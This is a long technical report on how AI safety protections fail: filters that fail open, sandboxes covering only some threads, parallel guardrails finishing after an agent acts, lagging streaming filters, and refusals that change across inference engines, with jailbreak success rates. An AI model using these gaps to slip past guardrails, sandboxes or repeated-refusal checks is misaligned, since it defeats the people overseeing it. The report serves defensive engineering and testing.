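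On these numbers, outages add less than 1% to the harm that the filter already misses, so failing open looks reasonable if outages are short and harmful requests are no more common during them than at other times. But someone who notices that the filter is down can send many harmful requests at once. In a region where the filter doesn't exist, all 100 harmful requests get through every day, ten times as many as with the filter. A brief failure and a permanent regional gap therefore call for different treatment, although Google's platform skips the screening in both cases.

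Routing data elsewhere can fill some regional gaps. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, since August 2026 customers have been able to turn off the rule that keeps Model Armor's processing within a jurisdiction, which lets them use features their own region lacks. A hospital or bank may not be legally allowed to do this. In practice, it would then have to find a filter that runs locally or stop using the model in that region.

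An integrator can also put its own software between the application and the filter. LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many model providers, has a Model Armor setting called fail_on_error that lets the integrator choose whether a request fails when the filter returns an error. The setting also covers attachments that the filter cannot scan, which matters because Google's built-in integration doesn't support screening documents, and Google Cloud tells customers to send those directly to the screening service. Another LiteLLM setting determines whether the guardrail runs by default. It starts as false, so an integrator who has configured the filter must still make sure that requests pass through it.

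### Partial protection on older systems

A protection can also start with only some of its restrictions. Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process limit its own access, has been able to restrict file access since Linux 5.13, but TCP connections (the usual kind of internet connection) only since Linux 6.7. Suppose a tool is designed to confine writes to one folder and block TCP connections, and someone runs it on Linux 6.6. The kernel rejects the tool's request because it includes a restriction that version doesn't support. The tool can then stop, or it can drop the network restriction and try again, which developers call "best effort". If it tries again, it confines writes as intended but leaves TCP connections unrestricted.

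Best effort is a sensible policy for developers who cannot know which kernels their users have. If they insisted on every restriction, people with older systems might turn the sandbox off and lose the file limits too. But the restrictions often depend on each other. Without the network limit, a command can send out any secret it can read. A developer can handle this by separating required restrictions from optional ones. The tool would stop if the kernel lacked support for a required restriction, but continue if only optional ones were missing. The tool can check which version of Landlock the kernel supports before running anything.

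Claude Code makes such a division on Linux, where it treats the filter for Unix sockets as optional, so failIfUnavailable doesn't catch a missing filter. Some of the 160 protected Linux machines in the fleet above could have those sockets open, and the company would still count them as sandboxed. Claude Code's sandbox panel shows that the filter is missing, but only to a user who opens it.

### Choosing a default and giving notice

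The right default can depend on the likely cause of a failure. When Claude Code's credential masking finds no match for the user's pattern on Linux, it leaves the file readable by default because the file may not contain the credential. Anthropic recommends the stricter option if the credential might be present but the pattern could miss it. If the file is too large to mask safely or isn't plain text, Claude Code blocks it entirely, because the file may well contain a credential that the software cannot hide.

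Failing open is defensible when a person is watching, knows the protection is missing and can still refuse an action. It is also defensible during a short outage of a filter that was one of several statistical protections. It is much harder to defend for an agent that runs overnight with access to passwords, or when the missing protection was the only hard limit. A company that has told customers or regulators that its agents run in a sandbox should also fail closed, even though some employees will lose the tool for a day. Vendors can reasonably make failing open the default for individual developers, provided that organisations can change the setting centrally and the product clearly shows when the protection is missing.

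A startup warning is adequate for a developer at the keyboard if it identifies the missing protection and lists what the agent can now reach. For an online filter, the response itself is the natural place to report whether screening ran, so that the application can handle an unscreened answer accordingly. Administrators need a central record. GitHub lets companies send Copilot's usage data to their own collector, and this data can include a summary of the policy in force without the contents of prompts. For the fleet of 1,000 machines, a daily count of sandboxes that failed to start would be enough. The count would be 140 on the first day, and the security team could begin with the 40 that need only a package installed.

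## How do threads, parallel checks and streaming change what is protected?

A process is a running program with its own memory. It can contain several threads, which each run their own sequence of instructions but share that memory.

A protection can start normally and still miss something if it covers only some of a program's threads or returns its result after the agent has acted.

### Restrictions that cover only some threads

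Linux attaches seccomp filters, which block chosen system calls, to individual threads rather than whole processes. Any process that a filtered thread later starts inherits the filter and keeps it even if it loads a different program (Linux man-pages, *seccomp(2)*). Landlock rules similarly restrict the thread that enforces them and its future children, but not the threads running beside it (Salaün 2026, *Landlock*).

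Suppose an agent program loads its libraries, one of which starts a background thread for logging, and then restricts itself to writing in one folder. The main thread can no longer write anywhere else, but the logging thread can. Salaün points out that threads "are not security boundaries". They share memory, so code that takes control of the restricted thread may be able to influence the unrestricted one. The restriction therefore protects much less than the developer probably thinks.

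QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, had a seccomp option that applied a filter to the main thread and any thread created afterwards, but missed at least one housekeeping thread that had started earlier. The developers' note on the fix, QEMU's *seccomp*, shows six threads in a running copy, two of them without the filter. Anyone who checked only the main thread would have concluded that the filter was on. Code linked into a program can also start threads before the filter is applied, as the Linux kernel's *seccomp* change log explains.

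The remedy for seccomp is the TSYNC option, available since Linux 3.17, which applies the new filter to every thread in the process. QEMU's developers adopted it. If another thread has already installed different filters, the call fails and returns that thread's ID, a positive number, instead of the usual −1. A program that checks only for −1 would treat this as success and keep running without the new filter on any thread.

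Landlock gained an equivalent option much later. Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)* lists it under Linux 7.0, with version 8 of Landlock's interface. Distributors sometimes add new features to older kernels, so a program should query the Landlock version instead of inferring it from the kernel version. Unlike seccomp's option, Landlock's overrides any Landlock rules the other threads had, according to Linux man-pages' *landlock_restrict_self(2)*.

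Before this option existed, developers used a library that made every thread apply the same rules to itself. Noack (2025), who proposed the new option in a kernel patch, explains that this leaves the threads with identical rules but in separate Landlock domains (groups of restricted threads). On some kernels, a rule that limits a thread to communicating within its own domain could therefore stop two threads of one program from signalling each other, until a later fix allowed it.

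The sample code in the kernel documentation shows how the guarantee can change with the kernel version. It follows the best-effort approach, so on a kernel without Landlock's TSYNC option it drops the option and continues. A developer who tests a multithreaded program on Linux 7.0 will find every thread restricted. On Linux 6.12, the same program gets the same success result, but threads that were already running stay unrestricted. A comment in the sample warns about this, but only someone reading the source code will see it.

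The simplest solution is to apply the restrictions before starting any threads, because new threads inherit them. Applying them early also covers files the program opens later, since Landlock doesn't restrict files that are already open. Another solution is to do the risky work in a new process that is restricted from the start. Coding agents that launch each shell command in its own sandbox already do this, so the problem mostly affects programs that sandbox themselves partway through, such as a Python server that has already loaded several large libraries. Linux shows the seccomp status of each thread separately, so an integrator can check them all.

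### Checks that run alongside the agent

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets a developer attach an input guardrail that checks the user's request. A blocking guardrail finishes before the agent starts. A parallel guardrail, the default, starts at the same time as the agent. This saves time, but OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time the guardrail rejects the request.

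Suppose a user makes a forbidden request to an agent that can issue refunds. The guardrail takes 400 ms to reach a verdict, and the agent takes 250 ms to make its first tool call.

| Time | Parallel guardrail | Blocking guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Guardrail and agent both start | Guardrail starts |
| 250 ms | Agent sends the refund | Guardrail is still running |
| 400 ms | Guardrail finds the violation and the SDK stops the run | Guardrail finds the violation and the agent never starts |

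The parallel guardrail gave the right answer 150 ms too late to prevent the refund. Stopping the run prevents further actions but doesn't reverse the refund. With a blocking guardrail, every legitimate request also has to wait for the check, so its first tool call leaves at 650 ms instead of 250 ms.

Whether a parallel guardrail finishes before the agent's first tool call depends on the environment. On a quiet test system it might take 200 ms and always finish first, but in production, with a busier classifier or a slower network, it might take 400 ms and may finish too late. A faster model or chip can cause the same problem by bringing the first tool call forward. Average times can hide these failures. If the guardrail is slower than the first tool call in 5% of runs, and its speed is unrelated to whether the request is harmful, about 5% of forbidden requests will reach a tool even if the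 classifier recognises them all.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when low delay matters more. Its sample code explicitly turns blocking on, but the first sample in the Python edition of *Guardrails* omits the setting, so a developer who copies it gets a parallel check. This does little harm if the agent only answers questions, because the main loss is some wasted computation. An agent that can spend money or delete files on its first step should have a blocking check.

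### Which agents and tools each check covers

Each of the SDK's checks covers only part of a workflow.

| Check | What it covers | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | The first agent in the chain | Alongside the agent by default, or before it |
| Output guardrail | The agent that produces the final answer | After that agent finishes |
| Tool guardrail | The custom function tools to which the developer attaches it | Before and after each call |
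| Human approval | Tool calls that need approval | Before the call |

It is easy to overlook the rule that input guardrails run only on the first agent in a chain. Suppose a developer builds a refund agent with an input guardrail and tests it on its own. The agent is first in the chain, so the guardrail runs and the tests pass. Later, a colleague adds a triage agent that reads each request first and hands refunds over. The refund agent's input guardrail no longer runs because the agent is now second, but its code hasn't changed and every legitimate refund still works.

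OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect. A tool guardrail on the refund function would run before the money left, whichever agent called the function and even if the input guardrail hadn't finished. An output guardrail would be too late to stop the refund, because it checks the final answer after the tools have run.

Tool guardrails apply only to functions that the developer has defined as tools in the SDK. They don't apply to the tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search and the code interpreter, or to the built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands and edit files. Handing a task to another agent also bypasses them. A shell command can do far more damage than most custom functions, so a developer who knows only that tool guardrails are on could easily overestimate the protection. For shell commands and file edits, OpenAI suggests human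 approval, which pauses the run until someone decides. The pause works even when the tool belongs to a nested agent.

Codex has an automatic reviewer for risky actions, but applications built with the SDK don't inherit it. Developers have to add their own, and for cybersecurity work OpenAI tells them to block the action if the reviewer is unavailable or takes too long.

### Filters that run behind a stream

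Chat applications usually stream an answer, showing each piece as the model generates it. A content filter can hold each piece back until it has checked it (buffered filtering), or let the text through immediately and check it in the background (asynchronous filtering).

If a model generates $r$ tokens per second and an asynchronous filter is $d$ seconds behind, about $r \times d$ tokens reach the reader before the filter can stop the answer. At 50 tokens a second, a filter one second behind lets 50 tokens through, or roughly 35 to 40 English words. If faster chips raise the speed to 200 tokens a second, the same filter, still one second behind, lets 200 tokens through.

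Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Bedrock, two services that host models for other companies, use buffered filtering by default and offer asynchronous filtering as an option to reduce delay. Suppose a model produces 50 tokens a second, the buffer holds 50 tokens, and a scan takes 0.2 seconds. A reader would wait about 1.2 seconds for the first words, whereas unbuffered text would appear almost immediately.

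| | Azure | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Buffered | Buffered |
| Stated limit on a late warning | About 1,000 characters | None beyond "until guardrails scan completes" |
| What asynchronous filtering gives up | Checking before display; possibly copyright cover for text flagged late | Checking before display; masking of sensitive information |
| Where the customer selects it | In the filter configuration for a deployment | In each request |

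The Azure column comes from Microsoft's *Content streaming* and the Bedrock column from AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. A thousand characters is about 250 tokens, at the usual estimate of four characters per token, so at 50 tokens a second the warning could come up to five seconds after the harmful text. The typical delay may be much shorter. An advantage of setting the limit in characters rather than seconds is that the amount of text it allows stays the same when the model gets faster.

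The loss of masking on Bedrock is unavoidable, because a filter can't hide a phone number that the reader has already seen. Microsoft expects the application to handle text that turns out to be harmful, for example by removing it from the screen. An application written for buffered filtering probably has no code for that, and some applications, such as one that reads the answer aloud, couldn't do it at all. Microsoft therefore recommends the buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools.

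On Azure, an auditor can find the customer's choice in the deployment's filter configuration. On Bedrock, the customer makes it in each request, so two applications that use the same guardrail can have different protection, and the auditor has to check their code or requests.

A buffered filter may check an answer in pieces, so the reader can see the beginning before the filter has read the end. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, Bedrock's agents apply the guardrail every 50 characters by default, which is less than a typical sentence. If a passage becomes recognisably harmful only near its end, the beginning may already be on the screen. A company that can't accept this must give up streaming and check the complete answer before showing it.

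### Races between threads

Filters and agents that run in parallel can also interfere with each other. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory without coordinating and at least one changes it. The result then depends on timing, and sometimes on the type of processor.

Suppose one thread of a server loads a new safety policy. It writes the rules into memory and then sets a "ready" flag to 1. A second thread waits until it reads the flag as 1 and then reads the rules. The program looks correct because the code writes the rules before it sets the flag.

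On an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs and many servers, a second thread that reads the flag as 1 will usually also read the new rules. An x86 core makes its writes visible to other cores in the order it performed them, and reads also appear to happen in order. ARM processors, which are in current Macs and a growing number of cloud servers, guarantee less about ordering, so the second thread may read the flag as 1 and still read the old rules. If the old rules were an empty list of forbidden actions, the server handles that request with no restrictions.

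The error was always in the program, but x86 hid it. The fix is to mark the write to the flag as a "release" and the read as an "acquire", which guarantees on either processor that a thread that sees the flag also sees the rules. Without these marks, a compiler may reorder the operations even on x86. Whether the error appears can also depend on how the program was built. Apple's Rosetta, which runs x86 programs on ARM-based Macs, uses a mode of the chip that follows x86's ordering, so an x86 build may work on a Mac where a native build of the same code fails.

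Ordinary tests on x86 are poor evidence here, however many times they pass. A race detector such as ThreadSanitizer is more useful because it looks for missing coordination between threads, even when the result is correct. It can only examine code that runs during the test, so the team should still test on the processors that its customers use.

Races can also occur between guardrails. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to a model, can run several checks on a request at once. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for independent checks, but warns that race conditions can cause wrong results when checks change the input. For example, if one check removes names and another removes account numbers, and both start from the original text, the later result could overwrite the earlier one and restore what the earlier check had removed. Checks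 that change the input should run one after the other.

### Safety settings that reach the wrong request

A server handles many requests at once, often computing them together in a batch. Each request may have its own safety settings, such as the user's age group or the tools an administrator has allowed. If the server stores these settings in a place that several requests share, one request can end up with another's settings or with none.

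An incident at OpenAI shows how one request can receive data meant for another, although it involved users' data and not safety settings. In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some people the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI traced the problem to redis-py, a library its servers used to fetch stored data over a pool of shared connections. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next request that used it. This usually caused an error, but the data looked valid if it happened to be of the expected type. The bug became serious when a change to OpenAI's servers caused a surge in cancelled requests, so a test with few cancellations could easily have missed it.

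If the shared connection had carried age settings, a child's request could have received an adult's settings. Besides fixing the library, OpenAI added checks that the data returned belongs to the user who requested it. A server can protect safety settings in the same way by storing the request's identity with them and stopping if it doesn't match the current request.

Settings can also get lost when a request moves from one thread to another. Python programs often keep them in context variables, which hold a separate value for each task. In Python 3.14, new threads start with a copy of these values by default only in the free-threaded build, which lets several threads run Python code at the same time. Suppose a server marks a user as a minor in a context variable and then starts a thread to run a tool. In the standard build, the new thread gets the variable's default value, and if that is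 "adult", the restriction no longer applies. Passing the settings to the tool explicitly avoids this problem, and a default of "minor" would make losing them much less harmful.

### seL4 on more than one core

Whether a proof about software applies can depend on how many processor cores are in use. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose developers have proved, with a computer checking each step, that its code behaves as its specification requires. Some engineers therefore propose it as a base for isolating untrusted software. The proof covers only particular configurations, all of which run the kernel on a single core. As of 2025, the project also supported multicore configurations but had not verified them.

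On a single core, the proof can treat the kernel's work as one sequence of steps during which no other program runs. On several cores, other programs keep running and changing memory while the kernel works. seL4's multicore version uses a lock so that only one core at a time can execute most of the kernel's code. This keeps execution close to the single-core case, but the lock, the code that runs outside it and the processor's memory ordering all need their own proofs.

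An integrator can call the kernel "proved" only in a single-core configuration that the project lists as verified. The multicore version shares much of the same code and may be very reliable, but an integrator who runs an agent on it can claim only that the kernel is well tested.

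## Does a model refuse the same requests on every inference engine?

A model's trained refusals come from its weights, so they need no extra package or policy file. But two inference engines can generate different text from the same weights and the same request. The model will usually refuse on any engine when its refusal is firm, but it may refuse a borderline request on one engine and answer it on another.

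The same model can refuse different requests on different engines for two main reasons. Some engines have default settings that change the prompt or how the model's output words are chosen, often without the user knowing. Engines also do the model's arithmetic in different orders, so the results are rounded differently. An integrator can correct the settings, but removing the rounding differences is difficult and sometimes impossible.

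### From weights to text

An engine produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. It puts the conversation into the model's chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends, and converts the result into tokens.
2. It runs the tokens through the model's layers, which mostly multiply and add large arrays of numbers. The output is a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.
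3. It may adjust the scores. A repetition penalty, for example, lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.
4. It picks a token. Greedy decoding, also known as temperature 0, takes the highest score. At a temperature $T$ above 0, the engine draws at random and gives token $i$, with score $z_i$, the probability $e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$.
5. It adds the token to the text and calculates new scores, until the model ends its answer or reaches a length limit.

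Hidden defaults can affect both the prompt and the choice of token. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama, a program for running models locally, inserts a start token into the prompt even if the user has already applied the template and asked Ollama to pass the text unchanged. LMDeploy, another engine, did the same with one of the models they tested. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which harms models that reason at length and need to repeat numbers and phrases.

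Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, recorded what each engine does by default. The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Transformers is Hugging Face's library, which researchers often treat as the reference implementation. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches the stated value.

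| Engine | Temperature | Top-p | Repetition penalty | Maximum new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 0.6 | 0.9 | None | 20 |
| vLLM 0.8.5 | 1.0 | Off | None | 16 |
| Ollama 0.31.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | No limit |

Suppose only two tokens could plausibly begin the answer to a harmful request, and the one that begins a refusal has a logit 2 higher. With vLLM's defaults in the table, the engine picks the other token with probability $1/(1+e^{2})$, or about 12%. With the transformers defaults, the lower temperature reduces this to 3.4%, and top-p then excludes the token. A developer who tested with one set of defaults and deployed with the other would see very different behaviour on this request from the same weights. Other versions of vLLM, or other ways of starting it, may use different defaults, so it is safest to set all these values explicitly.

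### How rounding can change an answer

Even when two engines use the same prompt and settings, their scores can differ slightly. Computers store most model weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 16-bit format, FP16, the only whole numbers available between 2048 and 4096 are the even ones. The sum 2048 + 1 therefore rounds back to 2048, and the order of addition matters:

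$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.$$

A model adds up thousands of numbers for each value it calculates, and the order depends on the engine's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. Some engines, including llama.cpp and Ollama, keep intermediate sums in a 32-bit format, which reduces rounding errors but also makes the results differ slightly from those of an engine that uses 16 bits throughout. When Pape and colleagues compared engines layer by layer, they found that small errors accumulated until a different token had the highest score, with no single layer responsible for the differences.

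Near a score of 12, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Suppose "Sorry" scores 12.008 and "Sure" scores 12.000 on one engine, so greedy decoding picks "Sorry". On another engine, a rounding error lowers "Sorry" to 12.000, creating a tie. PyTorch, which runs the calculations for transformers, breaks ties by taking the token with the lowest number in the model's vocabulary. LMDeploy searches the tokens in parallel and takes whichever tied token the search happens to return. If the engine picks "Sure", the model's later scores depend on that word, so the rest of the answer may be compliant too. An error of 0.008 would not have changed the choice if "Sorry" had led by a full point.

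Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows how one small difference can spread. The researchers gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same harmless request, to tell them about Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

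### Other users' requests

Those 1,000 runs used the same weights and engine, and greedy decoding involves no random draw. The differences came from batching. A server processes several requests together to use the chip more efficiently, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. When a batch is large, a kernel can compute each request's sum on a single core. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial results at the end. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

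One user's request can therefore alter the arithmetic behind another user's answer, although no information passes between them. If the server receives exactly the same batch again, it produces the same output, but users can't see or control what else is in the batch, so the variation looks random to them. Many people blame this variation on cores finishing in an unpredictable order, like the races between threads described earlier, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation is mostly wrong.

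Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower because they do not use the arrangements that suit small batches best. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

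The developers of SGLang soon reduced this slowdown. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), their deterministic mode was 34% slower on average than the normal mode, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. In 50 trials, a prompt that produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode produced only one in deterministic mode. At release, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large models, and needed further work for models split across more than two chips. The developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, even if only a few need repeatable answers. Their alternative generates tokens and then verifies them, so it doesn't require new kernels.

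Batch-invariant kernels make an engine's answers repeatable, but those answers may still differ from another engine's. If the repeatable answer to a request is harmful, every user who sends that request will get it. A company that uses the kernels for its safety tests but switches them off in production has tested a different configuration from the one it runs.

### How much the choice of engine matters

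Pape and colleagues measured the effect of the engine by keeping almost everything else the same. They compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with transformers, the reference, on five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Every model ran in 16-bit precision on the same type of chip. They applied the chat template themselves, used greedy decoding, sent one request at a time and repeated every test with twelve random seeds. The benchmarks covered school mathematics, graduate-level science, factual questions and programming.

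The gap in scores between the best and worst engine ranged from 0.09 to 16.6 percentage points. The largest gap was for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, which scored 78.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama. These gaps understate how many answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. This model's answers differed between the two engines on 27% of questions, more than 360 of 1,319.

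Most of that gap came from defaults that a user can correct. Removing Ollama's repetition penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing its extra start token raised it by 7.4. Pape and colleagues tested each correction separately, and the two gains add up to more than the whole gap, so the effects probably overlap. Removing LMDeploy's extra start token raised its score from 73.5% to 78.2%. After this correction, all the engines except Ollama were within about a quarter of a point of each other on this benchmark.

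Numerical drift had smaller effects, with no consistent direction. Pape and colleagues switched off prefix caching, which reuses calculations from earlier prompts that began with the same text and so changes how the engine splits up its arithmetic. They also changed how LMDeploy breaks ties. Such changes moved scores on the science benchmark GPQA by up to 3.5 points, a net change of seven answers out of 198.

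The gaps were similar at a temperature of 0.7 and when the engines that supported batching processed four requests at a time. The experiments did not cover busy production servers, where batch sizes change constantly, or hosted services, where a provider may alter the model or its settings without notice.

Masoudian and colleagues also found that the engine's effect depends heavily on the model. They tested three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias, using five ways of running a model: transformers directly, two software layers built on it, vLLM and Ollama. With greedy decoding, Gemma 3 1B's scores never changed by more than 1 point on average. Llama 3.2 1B's scores changed by 5.5 points on Ollama but hardly at all on vLLM, whereas Qwen2.5 1.5B's changed most on vLLM, by 2.5 points. An integrator therefore can't rely on results for a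 different model to choose a safe engine.

One of the software layers was LangChain, a toolkit for building applications. It ran the same engine with the same weights but changed Llama's scores by 4.9 points because it prepared the prompt differently. An integrator can therefore change a model's behaviour without replacing the engine.

Masoudian and colleagues also compared greedy decoding with each engine's default settings. The variance in scores between engines was 0.00074 with greedy decoding and 0.00190 with the defaults. They therefore attribute about 39% of the variance under default settings to the engines themselves, and the rest to random sampling and differing defaults. This split is approximate because the causes can interact. It has no direct bearing on refusals, because none of the six benchmarks was designed to measure them.

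### Jailbreaks on six engines

Pape and colleagues tested safety directly with JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They ran two models on the same six engines, again with twelve seeds, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 2.0 | 48.9 |
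| vLLM | 2.0 | 51.8 |
| llama.cpp | 2.0 | 48.2 |
| LMDeploy | 2.0 | 47.3 |
| SGLang | 2.0 | 47.1 |
| Ollama | 2.0 | 42.9 |

The 8.9-point spread is the difference between vLLM and Ollama. If a developer had tested the DeepSeek model with transformers, only switching to vLLM would have raised the attack success rate, by 2.9 points. The other four engines lowered it, either slightly or clearly. Without Ollama, the spread falls to 4.7 points.

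Ollama's result doesn't necessarily mean its users got a safer model. This model also did worst at mathematics on Ollama, largely because of the engine's hidden defaults. The same defaults may have made some harmful answers too muddled for the judge to count as successful attacks. Pape and colleagues tested their corrections only on mathematics and science questions, so nobody knows how much of the safety difference would remain if the settings matched.

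The DeepSeek model was also unusually likely to show differences between engines. Attacks on it succeeded about half the time on the reference engine, which suggests that many prompts were close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. Llama refused nearly everything, and its rate was the same on all six engines. The twelve seeds add little breadth to the evidence because they repeat the same prompts on the same model.

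The 8.9-point spread therefore can't serve as an estimate for other models. The Llama result suggests that the engine has less effect on models that refuse more readily, but two models are too few to establish this.

### Refusals that change between runs

A difference between two engines means little if answers vary as much when the same test is repeated on one engine. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) used one engine, vLLM, to send 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For each of the four models, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

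Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5% of requests changed label between seeds at temperature 0, 17% at 0.7 and 24% at 1.0. An engine's default temperature can therefore affect the consistency of refusals more than its rounding does.

Between 5% and 12% of requests changed label even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference because the engine makes no random draw. Larsen attributes these changes partly to floating-point arithmetic and partly to the judge, which could label similar answers differently. The labels also somewhat exaggerate the danger, since a change from refusal to partial compliance counts as much as a change to full compliance.

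The changes were concentrated in requests where the right response is debatable. A closer look at Llama counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that measure, 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. This pattern makes sense because small changes in the scores matter only when two tokens are nearly tied.

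In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) isolated the effect of batching by sending the same prompts to three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters in batches of different sizes, with greedy decoding. Automatic scoring found that 0.51% of the safety results changed, compared with 0.14% of results on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. But when he read 63 of the changed answers, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The rest were errors in the automatic scoring, which could, for example, count a reworded refusal as a change. Correcting for these errors lowered the safety rate to about 0.16%, close to the rate for ordinary questions.

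He then reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. With ordinary vLLM, 22 changed label again, but with batch-invariant kernels none did, and every output stayed exactly the same. This is strong evidence that the order of arithmetic caused these changes, although it comes from three small models on one type of chip.

Guardrail models can be inconsistent too, because they run on the same kinds of engine. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small classifier that detects prompt injections and jailbreaks. Its developers ran the same weights on two serving setups and found that the two could label the same input differently. An integrator who moves a guardrail to a faster engine should therefore repeat its tests, as they would for the main model.

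### Random variation or a loss of safety?

Counting changed answers doesn't show whether a model has become less safe. Suppose a tester sends $n$ harmful requests to two engines. Moving from the old engine to the new one, $u$ requests change from refusal to compliance and $s$ change from compliance to refusal. Then

$$\text{share of changed answers} = \frac{u+s}{n}, \qquad \text{rise in compliance} = \frac{u-s}{n}.$$

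If 10 of 1,000 requests switch from refusal to compliance and 10 switch the other way, 2% of the answers differ but the compliance rate stays the same. If all 20 switch to compliance, the rate rises by 2 percentage points, which is a systematic loss of safety on those requests.

Most of the evidence on rounding and batching looks like random variation. When Kadadekar extended his tests to 15 models, safety results changed about as often as ordinary ones. The changes leaned towards safety overall, with 159 going from compliance to refusal and 81 going the other way. The rate of change ranged from 0% to 2.4% across models. A model's type of safety training didn't predict its rate, and the best predictor was how often its text changed in general. Larsen's results also fit random variation, because full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, where labels changed most often. But he suggests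 that the answers at that temperature may just have been less coherent, which would be less reassuring.

Another of Kadadekar's experiments supports the more worrying reading. He varied which other requests shared a batch with the test prompt, and 28 of the 31 resulting changes were in the unsafe direction, which is unlikely to be chance. But the scoring was automatic, and most of the automatically detected changes he checked in his first experiment weren't real. He could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases. The experiment found no overall change in safety, although it could not have detected one smaller than 4.7 percentage points.

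Hidden defaults are a more likely source of systematic loss than rounding. An extra token or a repetition penalty affects every request in the same way, so its effects may not cancel out. In Pape and colleagues' benchmarks, these defaults greatly reduced accuracy, whereas rounding effects went in both directions. Nobody has shown that a hidden default makes a model comply with more harmful requests, and the Ollama jailbreak result suggests the opposite. An integrator can easily rule this out by comparing the exact tokens that reach the model on the old and new engines, and by setting the temperature, top-p, penalties and length limit to the values used in the safety tests.

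Random variation can still be harmful, because a user can ask again. If a model answers a forbidden request on 5% of independent attempts, a user who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this at temperatures above 0, because the engine samples randomly on each attempt unless the operator fixes the seed. Where one harmful answer would be serious, the integrator needs a separate check on the output or a limit on repeated attempts.

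Changing the model's numerical precision had much larger effects than rounding or batching in Kadadekar's related tests. He recommends testing precision first, then testing refusals on the engine, kernels and batch settings that will serve real users. The same test should include ordinary questions, so the tester can distinguish a specific loss of refusals from a general change in the model's text.

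## How much do chips and numerical precision matter?

Claude users can't normally tell which kind of chip produced an answer. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described how three overlapping bugs had made Claude's answers worse for some users since early August, despite the company's "strict equivalence standards" for its platforms.

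### Three bugs in Claude's servers

The earliest bug was a routing error, unrelated to the chips. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. From August 5, its routing software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the bug affected some users much more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%.

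On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code an obvious syntax error.

The remaining bug came from an attempt to fix an older one. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. The model calculated probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the program that translates code into the chip's instructions) moved some operations to 32 bits for speed. The probabilities 0.4003 and 0.4009 round to the same number in bf16 but remain distinct in 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation could therefore rank different tokens highest, and the most likely token could be dropped.

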